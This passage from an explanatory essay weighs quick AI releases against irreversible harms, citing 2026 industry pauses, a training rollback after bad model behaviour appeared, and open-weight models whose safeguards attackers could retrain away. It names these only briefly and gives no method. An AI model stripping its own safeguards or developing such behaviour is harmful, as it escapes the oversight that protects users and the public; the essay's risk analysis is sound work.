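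Competition didn't prevent the pauses of 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic announced their limits on internet access within two weeks of each other. But the pauses were short and followed embarrassing incidents. A company might find it much harder to hold back for a year over a danger nobody has seen yet. Anthropic wants the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way of slowing down together, which would make caution less of a disadvantage for any one company.

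People who favour quick release reply that a company can have both speed and safety if it can reverse its mistakes. For example, when Anthropic rolled back a training run in February, it lost only three days of training because it had a saved copy of the model from before the bad behaviour appeared.

An organisation can't roll back harm that has left its control. A company can replace a stolen password but can't take back customers' stolen medical records. Banks can't always recover a payment. The malicious package of July 2026 had already run on 15 systems when PyPI removed it. Software updates don't repair a manufactured chip, and nobody can recall a pathogen that has started to spread.

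Releasing an AI model can be irreversible. When OpenAI published its gpt-oss models for anyone to download, it warned that determined attackers could retrain them to remove their safeguards, and that it could not then add protections or revoke access. For releases like this, the organisation has to do all its checking beforehand, and L should be the full loss, with no reduction for a quick recovery.
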